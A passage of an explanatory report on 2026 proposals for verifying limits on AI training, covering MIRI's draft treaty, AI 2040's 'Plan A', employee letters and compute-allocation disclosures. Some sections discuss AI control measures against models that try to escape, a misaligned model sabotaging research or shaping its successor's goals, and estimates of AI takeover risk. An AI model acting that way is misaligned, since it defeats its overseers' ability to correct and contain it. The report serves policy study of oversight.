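Private owners could keep their chips under consolidation. A large data centre could stay where it was once inspectors had secured it and installed their equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally move into larger monitored facilities, but their owners could still use them over the internet. Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved early. In the United States, a compulsory purchase would require fair compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

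So that inspectors could reach every site, the draft suggests that each be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. The CTB could tell a country with too many sites to reduce the number. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, because an owner might otherwise report chips as scrap and repair them elsewhere.

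Gathering chips in fewer places would also make them easier to disable if a country broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a country that expected to lose its data centres quickly would have less reason to cheat. But a rival acting on false suspicions could also disable the chips more easily, which might lead a nervous government to hold some back.

### Factories stop until inspectors can track their output

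Under Article VI, any plant that the CTB could not yet track would have to stop making AI chips. It could restart once the CTB declared its monitoring acceptable, even while the ban on frontier training continued. A well-prepared plant might not have to close at all. The same plants could keep making phone chips, which inspectors can distinguish from AI chips because AI chips have large high-speed memory and specialised circuits.

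Monitoring would cover high-speed memory as well as processors, and would continue until the finished chip was running in a declared facility. Scher estimates that about three factories make nearly all the main processors for AI chips, though he calls this speculative. China's own chip industry would need monitoring too. Taiwan, where most production takes place, could not easily sign as a state, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

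Factory monitoring also has a precedent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed American and Soviet inspectors to spend 13 years at the gates of former missile plants, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much smaller and their capabilities are harder to judge from the outside, so inspectors would have to work inside the chip plants.

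Members could generally buy chips from one another, but not sell them to countries outside the agreement. Sales of chip-making machines, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. The rule for machines would be stricter because a factory could supply a country with chips long after that country had left the agreement, while a chip is typically useful for only a few years. For the same reason, the Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world made each year, even if inspectors could track them all.

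The United States and China could each veto the CTB's decisions, so either could keep the other's factories closed by refusing to accept that they were monitored well enough. This would give both countries a strong reason to let inspectors in early, but either could also use its veto to protect its own chip industry.

### Chips that inspectors cannot verify are switched off

Article VII applies a similar rule to existing chips. If the CTB could not rule out that certain chips were doing forbidden work, their owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The owner could turn them on again for permitted work when verification improved.

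The switch-off rule lets a halt begin before good verification technology exists. At first, inspectors might know only that a data centre was off. Once they had limited its network links, they might let it serve customers, and with better tools they might allow small experiments too. Each improvement would be worth money to the data centre's owner, so the owner would have a reason to help develop the tools.

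The veto could weaken this rule. The text does not make clear whether the two powers can veto the CTB's finding. If they can, the United States could refuse to switch off an American data centre that inspectors could not verify, and China could do the same with its own. A disagreement about a factory would normally keep production stopped, but a disagreement about chips that were already running might leave them running.

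### Inspectors, cameras and slow cables

Scher and colleagues argue that until secure monitoring hardware exists, either inspectors must stay at the data centre permanently or the chips must stay off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. Inspectors and cameras can confirm that chips have not left a building, but not what the chips are calculating.

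Limits on network speed could slow training across groups of chips while barely affecting inference. Groups training the largest Llama 3.1 model together would have to exchange about 405 billion numbers after every step, or 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Over a link of 25 gigabits a second, one exchange would take more than four minutes, compared with seconds in a normal training cluster. For inference, a group of chips that wrote 10,000 words a second would use about a fifty-thousandth of the link's capacity.

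With training methods that need only a hundredth of the bandwidth, like those from Google DeepMind, the exchange would take less than three seconds. Inspectors would then have to make the link a hundred times slower to get the same effect. This is one reason the agreement also restricts research on distributed training. Instead of slowing the link, the CTB could limit the speed of the chips themselves or the kinds of numbers they may calculate with.

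Inspectors could also re-run a sample of the work that the operator had declared. Scher compares this with cryptocurrency, where checking an answer takes far less computing than finding it. Suppose each entry in the operator's records covers 1,000 chip-hours. On MIRI's assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours, so the operator would need about 280 false entries to hide it. If inspectors repeated a random 1% of all entries, the chance that they would pick at least one false entry is:

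1 − 0.99^280 ≈ 94%

Inspectors could therefore catch a large violation by checking a small sample. The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict which entries inspectors will choose, and that repeating a false entry always exposes it.

Inspectors could use measurements of power use and network traffic to decide where to look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The operators in that work were not trying to hide anything, though. A cheating state would disguise its training, and nobody had systematically tested such software on disguised training.

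### How long would secure chips take?

The agreement treats continuous inspections as a temporary measure. Article VII would have the CTB lead work on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), which are checks built into chips or attached to them. Reliable HEMs would let governments monitor chips remotely, and owners might no longer have to move their chips to central sites.

Existing chips have some of the parts. H100s count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, and an owner can reach them through the chip's built-in software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers these counters too weak to use against a hostile owner and describes two stronger designs. One spreads about 10,000 small security circuits across a new chip, each of which can stop the chip if the chip lacks a valid licence. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors,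 and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100-sized chip. The other design puts a second processor in a tamper-proof case, like the one in the Compute Pause Button plan. This processor is easier to protect physically, but the whole system fails if someone breaks into it.

The main source for development times is CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). It estimates that leading chip companies could make the hardware secure enough in 18 months to four years, depending on who might attack it. Scher and colleagues use the study's estimate for a capable state that would tamper with chips in secret but face serious consequences if caught. Against such a state, an ideal solution would take two to five years, although weaker protection might be ready within months. They saw little progress after the study's publication, so they count the two to five years from late 2025.

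Installing the hardware would take more time. Scher and colleagues think workers could add it to existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. They also cite the CNAS study's four-year estimate, but that is for producing new secure chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise treats the four years as the time needed for widespread deployment after development is complete. MIRI's shorter estimate for retrofits therefore does not contradict the study.

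A forecasting essay, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, is less optimistic. It cites an estimate that installing one type of retrofit, the second processor in a tamper-proof case, would take two to four years, and it allows three to five years to replace all the chips in major data centres.

| Source | Development | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, retrofits | 2–5 years | 1–2 years | 3–7 years |
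| Scher and colleagues, new chips | 2–5 years | About 4 years | 6–9 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, new tamper-proof chips | 3–7 years | 3–5 years | 6–12 years |

By MIRI's estimate, counting from late 2025, retrofits would be in place between late 2028 and late 2032. Some work might go faster. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the second processor in under two years. But the CNAS estimates assume that the leading chip companies do the work, and according to the forecasting essay, those companies have not led the work on tamper protection. Governments that had signed a treaty could order the companies to start.

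Hardware that only shows signs of tampering would be easier to make than hardware that prevents it. CNAS recommends tamper-evident hardware as an intermediate step where inspectors can visit occasionally. This would suit MIRI's agreement because inspectors would already be at the data centres. Their number could fall as the hardware improved, even before chips could resist a determined state without inspectors.

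Updating the software inside existing chips to track their location would be faster still. Governments could include the tracking in security updates that owners want anyway, but an owner with something to hide could refuse them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore treats such tracking as an extra check, mostly useful against private individuals.

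Each country would also have to trust the new hardware. An American company might design a monitoring chip with a hidden flaw that let Washington spy on Chinese data centres, or a factory might add one without the designer's knowledge. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to detect such changes, finds that no single one gives enough protection, and recommends combining several. That would add to the work needed before two rivals could rely on the same chip.

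### Military and intelligence sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies own large computer centres, some of which would exceed 16 H100-equivalents even if they did no AI work. The agreement does not exempt these centres, but it would allow the CTB to use more automated checks at sensitive sites, give foreign inspectors less access and impose stricter security rules on their visits. The two powers would work out the details with the agencies concerned.

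This arrangement makes the agreement easier for generals to accept, but it relies on automated tools at the sites where cheating would be hardest to discover, and those tools will take years to build. Until then, a military data centre would have to admit inspectors after all, or switch off its AI chips under the same rule as everyone else. If governments quietly made exceptions, a lot of computing could be at stake. A secret site with 1,000 H100s could complete a run at the training ceiling in less than 12 days.

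Keeping AI chips apart from other computers might help. Article V asks countries to do this where possible, so an agency could move its AI chips to a building that inspectors may enter and keep its other systems elsewhere. Scher and colleagues do not insist on it, because companies often house the two together and separating them might cost more than it saved. They also recognise that countries may see special treatment for military sites as unfair. That would be a particular problem for smaller members, which would have to open their own data centres while the United States and China negotiated the terms for theirs.

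### Destroying the chips instead

A stricter agreement could close the factories for good and destroy the existing chips, which would greatly lengthen breakout time. A country with 10,000 H100s in storage could switch them on and pass 10^24 FLOP in just over a day. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the chips and the industry that made them were gone, rebuilding might take a decade or more, and other governments would probably notice in time to intervene.

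They nevertheless chose monitoring, because they think inspectors can track chips well enough and do not want to give up the benefits of existing AI. The right to keep using chips also gives countries a reason to join. Destruction would be safer if inspectors could not verify chip use, or if governments doubted they could respond to a breakout within days. Inspectors would still have to search, since a country could destroy its declared chips and hide others. Any hidden chips would then be worth more to their owner, because nobody else would have many left. Better algorithms would also shorten the breakout time again each year.

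## Mid-2026: AI 2040's "Plan A" and the call for verification tools

Until 2026, most demands for verified limits on AI training came from campaigners and policy researchers. On 4 June that year, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in a blog post that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. Several reports, including SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), presented the post as a call for a pause.

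Anthropic asked only for the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that alignment research and society could keep up, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Developers would agree on a coordinated and verifiable way to do this, to use if advanced systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage the risks. Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but expected rivals to race ahead of any company that stopped alone. Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) adds that the company planned to organize talks with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies.

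Anthropic's trigger would be as hard for outsiders to check as the ban on AIs improving AIs in "A Narrow Path", because the trigger depends on how much of a company's research its models do.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of several companies made a similar request to the US government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked it to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

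The letter had 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous, when akrolsmir copied the list on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, and Willison (2026) names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among them. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to a report in The Information listed by The AI Daily Brief.

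The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this restraint helped it win so many signatures, as did its use of "pacing" rather than "pause" or "shutdown". Like MIRI's Off Switch, the letter would have governments build the means to stop training while it continued, and decide later whether to use them. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the leading laboratories were close to agreeing that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that none felt able to begin one alone.

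Voluntary restraint by one company does not solve that problem. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace announced by Anthropic were a good first step, but he wanted pacing that was predictable, verifiable and common to all the leading developers.

### A deal between two governments

Earlier in July, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a much more detailed proposal. *AI 2040* (2026), usually known by its subtitle, "Plan A", describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's previous scenario, AI 2027, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

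The authors call Plan A a recommendation, but it also contains a lot of forecasting. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as the authors think they really would and obstruct the United States when they have reason to. The recommendation therefore consists of the deal and its rules: shared control of chips, published research, a common limit on AI capability and a long pause before superintelligence. The dates, chip counts and growth rates are part of the scenario rather than the recommendation.

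In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new administration reaches a deal with China in 2029. China accepts because it shares some American fears and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. Other countries join later in return for access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but they have little say over the rules.

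### Where the chips go

The US and Chinese governments begin by ordering the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that the companies comply. They trace existing chips through sales records and search for large data centres. The governments then move the chips into licensed sites, called whitesites, where each side can inspect the other's work.

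Alexander reports an estimate that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research and development. In one branch, China hides about 500,000. This matches the 1.5% that the search would miss if China owns about 33 million, or a sixth of the world's total.

By MIRI's standards, a hidden project of this size would be disastrous. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 500,000 H100s would pass their training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 34 minutes and could match the computing power used to train Grok 4 in 12 days. Plan A can tolerate such a project because the world's legal research would have about 200 times as much computing power. In the branch where China cheats, the hidden project reaches the level of top human experts only around 2043, and superintelligence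 about a year later.

This forecast depends on how much the hidden project can learn from everyone else. Plan A requires "total research transparency", under which companies publish their algorithms but keep their model weights secret. Outsiders could then judge how safe each model was, and companies would have less reason to invest in new algorithms because competitors could copy them. A hidden project could copy them too, so the authors want most progress to come from larger training runs, which a project with few chips cannot imitate.

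Building so many chips creates another danger, because either country could use its own for a rapid AI race if the deal collapsed. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country's data centres would be within easy reach of the other's weapons. American data centres would go to places such as Mongolia, and Chinese ones to places such as Canada. MIRI's report had mentioned data centres in third countries as an option, but its draft agreement did not include them.

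A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Mongolia's grid supplies only about two gigawatts, roughly twice what a single recent training run needed. The project replied that the industry would need new power stations anyway and could build them in Mongolia. But large data centres and power stations take time to build, so this deterrent would be weak in the deal's first years.

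### Two stops and a rising limit

Frontier training stops twice in the scenario. The deal opens with what one participant in the discussion called a "temporary full shutdown". By 2030 the monitoring infrastructure is ready and training resumes inside the whitesites. In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the capability limit, while companies and researchers keep using their existing models.

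| Date in the scenario | AI development | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2029 | Companies race to build stronger models | No joint monitoring |
| 2029 | The deal begins with a temporary shutdown | Governments trace chips and prepare whitesites |
| 2030 | Training resumes under the deal | Monitoring infrastructure is ready |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise the capability limit together | Each side audits the other's whitesites |
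| Mid-2030s | The limit stops at the level of top human experts | Audits continue |
| 2037 | The pause continues | Reliable lie detectors have appeared |
| 2040 | Aligned AI takes over some powers of government, and superintelligence follows | Governments are confident that no hidden project exists |

Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring whitesites to take one to two years to prepare. MIRI estimated that adding secure hardware to existing chips would take three to seven years from late 2025. The scenario's date of 2030 falls within that range, but meeting it would require serious work to start well before the deal. If governments waited until 2029 to begin and MIRI's estimate was right, they would have to extend the shutdown until sometime between 2032 and 2036, or let training resume with weaker checks.

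The lie detectors are more speculative. One author put the chance of inventing them in such a scenario at about two in three, and said the argument for Plan A did not depend on them. Another said that lie detectors, along with ways to verify AI work without exposing secrets, would let governments rule out a hidden project by 2040. That author expected investigators to find a project of that size even without lie detectors, but was less sure of it.

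### What allows each increase

Under Plan A, existing AI companies would still train the models and could sell them worldwide. To train a stronger model, a company would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the model will not cause a catastrophe. The two countries would raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount.

For AIs no more capable than top human experts, the safety cases would rest mainly on "control", meaning precautions that should work even if an AI wants to escape or do harm. AIs from other companies and countries would watch each model's actions and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Researchers would read the model's written reasoning and build deliberately misaligned models to test the defences. Guards would search people leaving the data centre for storage devices.

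The network connection would also be so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades, which would make it hard to run a worldwide business. The weights of today's largest public models fill about a terabyte. If copying them had to take 20 years, the connection could carry only about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or fewer than 300 words a second. For a model a hundred times larger, the limit would be about 26,000 words a second, which is still very little for a site serving millions of people. Operators would probably need faster connections and some other way to detect stolen weights in the traffic.

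During the pause in the mid-2030s, billions of copies of these AIs would work on alignment. Alexander describes this stage as lasting about ten years, although the scenario allows only about five before the handover in 2040. Governments would make the handover only when they were very certain that the AIs were aligned. The AIs would then have the final say over a few matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while elected or appointed leaders would still make ordinary policy.

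Superintelligence requires a higher standard of proof. In the story it comes soon after 2040, but Alexander says humanity should wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs wanted that long to be sure.

### Why not wait longer?

AI 2040 does not expect the deal to last indefinitely. Alexander cites the American-Russian nuclear treaties, which lasted for decades but were suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. A hidden project would also make progress every year, and better chips and algorithms would eventually make dangerous training feasible for a university. Like Carlsmith, Alexander also considers the risk of other catastrophes during a long delay.

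"Plan A" considers the first danger the largest. It estimates a roughly 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before the hidden project could match top human experts, and a roughly 10% chance that such a project would get that far undetected before 2040.

### Plan A and MIRI's agreement compared

The two plans allow very different amounts of AI progress while verification tools are being built. MIRI's agreement would stop training above 10^24 FLOP at once, before better tools existed. Plan A would let companies train until 2029, stop them briefly, and let them continue once monitoring is ready.

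MIRI's six-stage path also lets training continue while governments test their tools, but it ends in a ban. In Plan A's scenario, the first shutdown ends within about a year, and the next few years bring change too fast for most people to call a slowdown. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. The American government pays each citizen a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans have paid work.

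MIRI would keep the restrictions on larger training runs until alignment research succeeds, however good the monitoring becomes. Plan A lets frontier training resume in 2030 once monitoring is in place, and requires proof of alignment only for the handover and for superintelligence. Below that level, companies need only show that they can contain their models.

The final conditions are therefore similar, and the main disagreement is about what AI people may build before meeting those conditions. The AI Futures Project relies on AIs at the level of top human experts to solve alignment, the kind of reliance Scher and colleagues warn against.

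Under the AI Futures Project's fallback, governments would pause at whatever lower level was safe if control stopped working below the level of top human experts, and they would extend the pause if alignment took longer than expected. But a longer pause would give a hidden project more time, and the group estimates that one could succeed in the early 2040s. Governments could safely wait beyond that only if they had found every hidden project by then.

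### Critics who want stricter limits

Several commenters thought Plan A would let too much research continue. One expected researchers to discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make control of data centres useless. This commenter wanted laws against spreading new AI knowledge, similar to the American restrictions on military radar, and would have preferred to dissolve the AI companies.

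The authors answered that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety cases. They were open to stricter rules if enough political support appeared. Another participant pointed out that the commenter's proposal would place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, so both governments would learn of the dangerous algorithm and could run it in secret.

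A second critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress at all, and illustrated this with a hypothetical story. An Indian company publishes a vague account of a new training method, and academics suspect that it has made the company's model smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. Before the two countries' regulators get anywhere, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. The critic guessed that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most.

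That estimate matters because Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, accepted in a podcast that publication alone would not discourage research enough. Most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators. If they only halved the rate of progress, the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that MIRI assumed would fall to about 1.7-fold. Developers in 2040 would still need about 240 times less compute than in 2030 for the same result, which would benefit anyone with hidden chips.

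The same critic would rather dismantle the chip industry, as governments would do under the strictest variant of MIRI's agreement. AI 2040 said this might be as good as Plan A or better, and described it as a version of its own Plan S, a long global shutdown. Its concern was that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage in a world full of legal AI, but might be decisive in a world without it. The critic replied that chips probably wear out after about five years, that spies would more likely than not discover the hidden project, and that a hidden superintelligence would have fewer robots and data centres to seize. Neither side had a model that settled the question, and AI 2040 said the answer was not obvious.

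A staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that helped produce Plan A, preferred the opposite approach, in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. This might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and would leave fewer chips for a sudden race if the deal failed. Tom Davidson raised the same danger in an essay for Forethought, a research group, comparing Plan A's growing stock of chips to dry tinder. One reader of the essay asked whether governments should also slow chip production, since nobody knows how quickly a country that broke the deal could gain a decisive advantage. Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to prevent such an advantage, but it works only if each government would attack the other's data centres in time.

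Others rejected the idea that people could control millions of AIs as capable as the best human experts. One commenter compared the scenario to science fiction in which the author delays the AI takeover to fit in more human drama. The authors replied that transparency and a slower pace would make the safety cases strong enough. No one has yet tested control on AIs that capable, so a cautious government would want evidence from weaker models before each increase in capability.

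### Critics who doubt that it could work

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A does not explain why either country would keep accepting the deal as its leaders, technology and relative power changed. Supporters call the deal "trustless", meaning it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman answers that each country would still have to trust the original chip declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes.

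Friedman also cites the AI Futures Project's assessment of verification. Plan A requires declarations and equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, yet the assessment lists many essential systems that do not exist. Core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring had not started or was behind schedule. The project keeps a public list of the remaining work. These gaps support the request in "Pacing the Frontier", because a deal in 2029 would need much of this technology soon after governments signed.

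According to the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, *AI 2040* has another gap that makes it only half of a deal. The plan describes in detail how governments would see what all the chips were doing, but not how they would make decisions. This matters most when they disagree about a safety case. If both countries must raise the limit together, either could presumably block an increase, but it is less clear how one could make the other lower the limit after a model proved dangerous. MIRI's draft at least has a procedure for emergency cuts.

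One commenter asked why China's leaders would sign a deal that might make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer but weaken the party officials who would have to approve it. Someone replied that those officials would be in greater danger if the United States reached superintelligence first, and that China had too few chips to win the race. But the same person conceded that Beijing still treated AI as no more than an important economic and military technology. On that view, China would have a good reason to sign only after its leaders changed their minds about what AI could become.

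A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that a US government convinced of the danger would take over the AI companies, using emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act. Many voters dislike the companies, so a presidential candidate could gain by promising a takeover. Plan A leaves the companies in private hands, but this reader doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave them there. A takeover would not necessarily prevent a deal with China, but officials would then be inspecting a rival government's AI projects instead of private businesses.

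Other critics called the chip controls a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, recalling a Washington insider's complaint that technology executives treated ordinary regulation as something only a world dictatorship could enforce. His reply is more convincing for chips than it would be for research. Plan A mainly monitors factories and data centres and requires companies to publish their algorithms, so it depends less on the surveillance of researchers that worried Carlsmith about MIRI's agreement.

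## August to December 2026: slowdowns proposed to buy time for a treaty

In "Plan A", the United States and China make their deal before either imposes strict rules on its own AI companies. In August 2026, a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project considered having the US government slow American companies first and use the time to work towards an agreement with China. The slowdown could begin with almost no preparation because American companies are already subject to American law.

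*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay posted in June, argued for slowing research rather than individual training runs. It described serious drawbacks to six-month training pauses, bans on new data centres and taxes on AI output. It recommended instead a hard cap on the compute that companies use for internal research, so that algorithms would improve more slowly.

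### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project put forward four options, in rising order of difficulty, and advised governments to choose only one of the middle two.

| Option | What companies must do | What auditors check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all compute to serve customers | That no compute goes to research or training |
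| Minimum shares | Spend at least 70% of compute on customers and 25% on published safety research | How each company divides its compute, and whether it publishes the safety work |
| Older models only | Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Which models helped with the research |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of catastrophe below a set level, for example 1% a month | The company's precautions and plans |

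The temporary pause is the only option that would halt frontier training. The project treats it as a stopgap until auditors can enforce one of the other options, after which training would resume at a slower rate. Better auditing would therefore be enough to end the pause, even without new evidence about safety.

The minimum shares would leave companies 5% of their compute for making AI more capable. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because companies would have to publish whatever they did with the 25%. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the experiments less useful. The project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

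The nine-month rule would matter most if AI began to speed up its own development. People who doubt this will happen could accept the rule without giving up much, since they would expect it to change little. The rule would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

The project considers the risk limit the best system in principle, because it would reward companies for using safer methods as well as for going slowly. However, the suggested limit of 1% a month is very high. It comes to about 11% a year, more than 5,000 times the 0.002% that the Existential Risk Observatory proposed in 2024. Three companies at the limit would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. The project defends the figure by estimating that development at full speed would carry a 75% risk of AI takeover, and that the United States could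 reduce this only to about 40% while staying ahead of China. The limit would also depend on the judgement of outside assessors. Companies would lobby them, and a government could turn them against a company it disliked.

Competition from China also limits how long an American slowdown could last. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because they benefit greatly from training on the output of American models and using American algorithms. A slowdown in the United States alone could therefore gain about a year at most, and the project would let American companies speed up again if China was about to take the lead. It thinks an international agreement could gain years, and perhaps decades.

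The project's members were confident that strict limits should begin once AI could fully automate software engineering, which they expected between 2027 and 2030. They disagreed about whether to impose such limits immediately, but all wanted to start with trials.

The Institute for Progress would wait for clearer evidence. It proposes that governments first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company would have to move resources to new applications or to safety only if it passed a threshold. This approach would have little downside if the danger never appeared, but someone would still need access to companies' internal information to know whether they had passed a threshold.

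### What a compute disclosure would contain

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland, a co-author of the August proposals, proposed a way to provide that view. He wanted AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors to verify the reports. Lifland thinks these disclosures, known as VCAD, are necessary for nearly any slowdown short of switching off the chips.

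The argument is that a company can evade almost any rule by breaking it on chips that auditors do not watch. For instance, if a law required companies to monitor their AI agents, a company could run unmonitored agents on an undeclared cluster. Auditors therefore have to verify that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company has no other chips.

A week later, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how a company would make such a disclosure:

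1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time it took and the person or customer responsible. One sample entry records a research job of 96,000 chip-hours, along with its code and dataset.
2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much capacity stood idle.
3. AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs. A job counts as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer.
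4. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects that it has classed as harmless.
5. An outside auditor verifies the report.

The company would pick the 30 projects at random, in proportion to the compute they used. Suppose capabilities research secretly made up a tenth of the compute in this supposedly harmless group. The chance that at least one such project would appear in the sample is:

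1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If the hidden research made up only 1%, the chance would fall to 26%, although repeated reports would raise it. Readers would also have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

Some evidence would be missing from the start. Some customers' contracts forbid an AI company to keep their conversations, so the log would show how much they used the model but not what for. A company could also rent chips elsewhere or use another company's models for its research. In the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) consider outside compute and misclassified research among the most worrying loopholes, partly because staff might exploit them without deliberately lying.

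They concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a real limit would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They think extra measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6%. They would also put the reports in documents backed by legal penalties, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Later reports might go in financial statements, which executives would have to sign with more care.

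Companies can begin without a law. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well staff oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures, but until they do, the public has to rely on the company's own account.

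### Moving compute from research to customers

Larsen and Dean would use the disclosures to enforce a cap on capabilities research. Their illustration shows how an AI company might divide its compute before and after:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
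| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Compute for capabilities research would fall by a factor of 3.4, and most of the freed compute would go to serving customers. Companies could sell this extra capacity, so the plan would cost them less than switching chips off. More people might use AI even as it improved more slowly.

However, such a cap limits only the share of compute used for capabilities research, so the amount of research could still grow with the company. If the company in the illustration doubled its compute every year, its capabilities research would return to its original size after about 21 months. To make the slowdown last, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or also limit the total number of chips.

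Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AIs improve AI faster and faster) by a year. Any such estimate depends on a forecast of what would happen without the cap. For its August proposals, the AI Futures Project used median forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland and assumed that restrictions would begin once AI had automated software engineering. It left 5% of compute for capabilities research, then added another 5% because safety research would also produce some ideas for making AI stronger. The November cap is looser but begins on a fixed date.

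Companies would also have to stay under the cap. If an error of 6% means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the law allowed. Larsen and Dean say that they published the proposal quickly because the matter was urgent, and that they are not very confident in any of its details.

They think AI would most likely take over even after a year's delay. They therefore want governments to use the year to set up a lasting system, either Plan A or Plan S, a long global shutdown for which they cite MIRI's agreement. A year would be enough to prepare either plan only if the work went unusually well or was already under way. Alexander expected Plan A's monitoring equipment alone to take one to two years, and MIRI's estimates for secure hardware were longer.

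A slowdown that only postponed training runs would achieve less than one that also restricted research. Lifland warns of a "software overhang", in which researchers keep finding better methods while they wait and then use them all at once. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a six-month delay lets the next run achieve 1.7 times as much with the same compute. China might also steal the unused methods and apply them first. The project therefore wants to restrict both research and training.

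### What Anthropic offered

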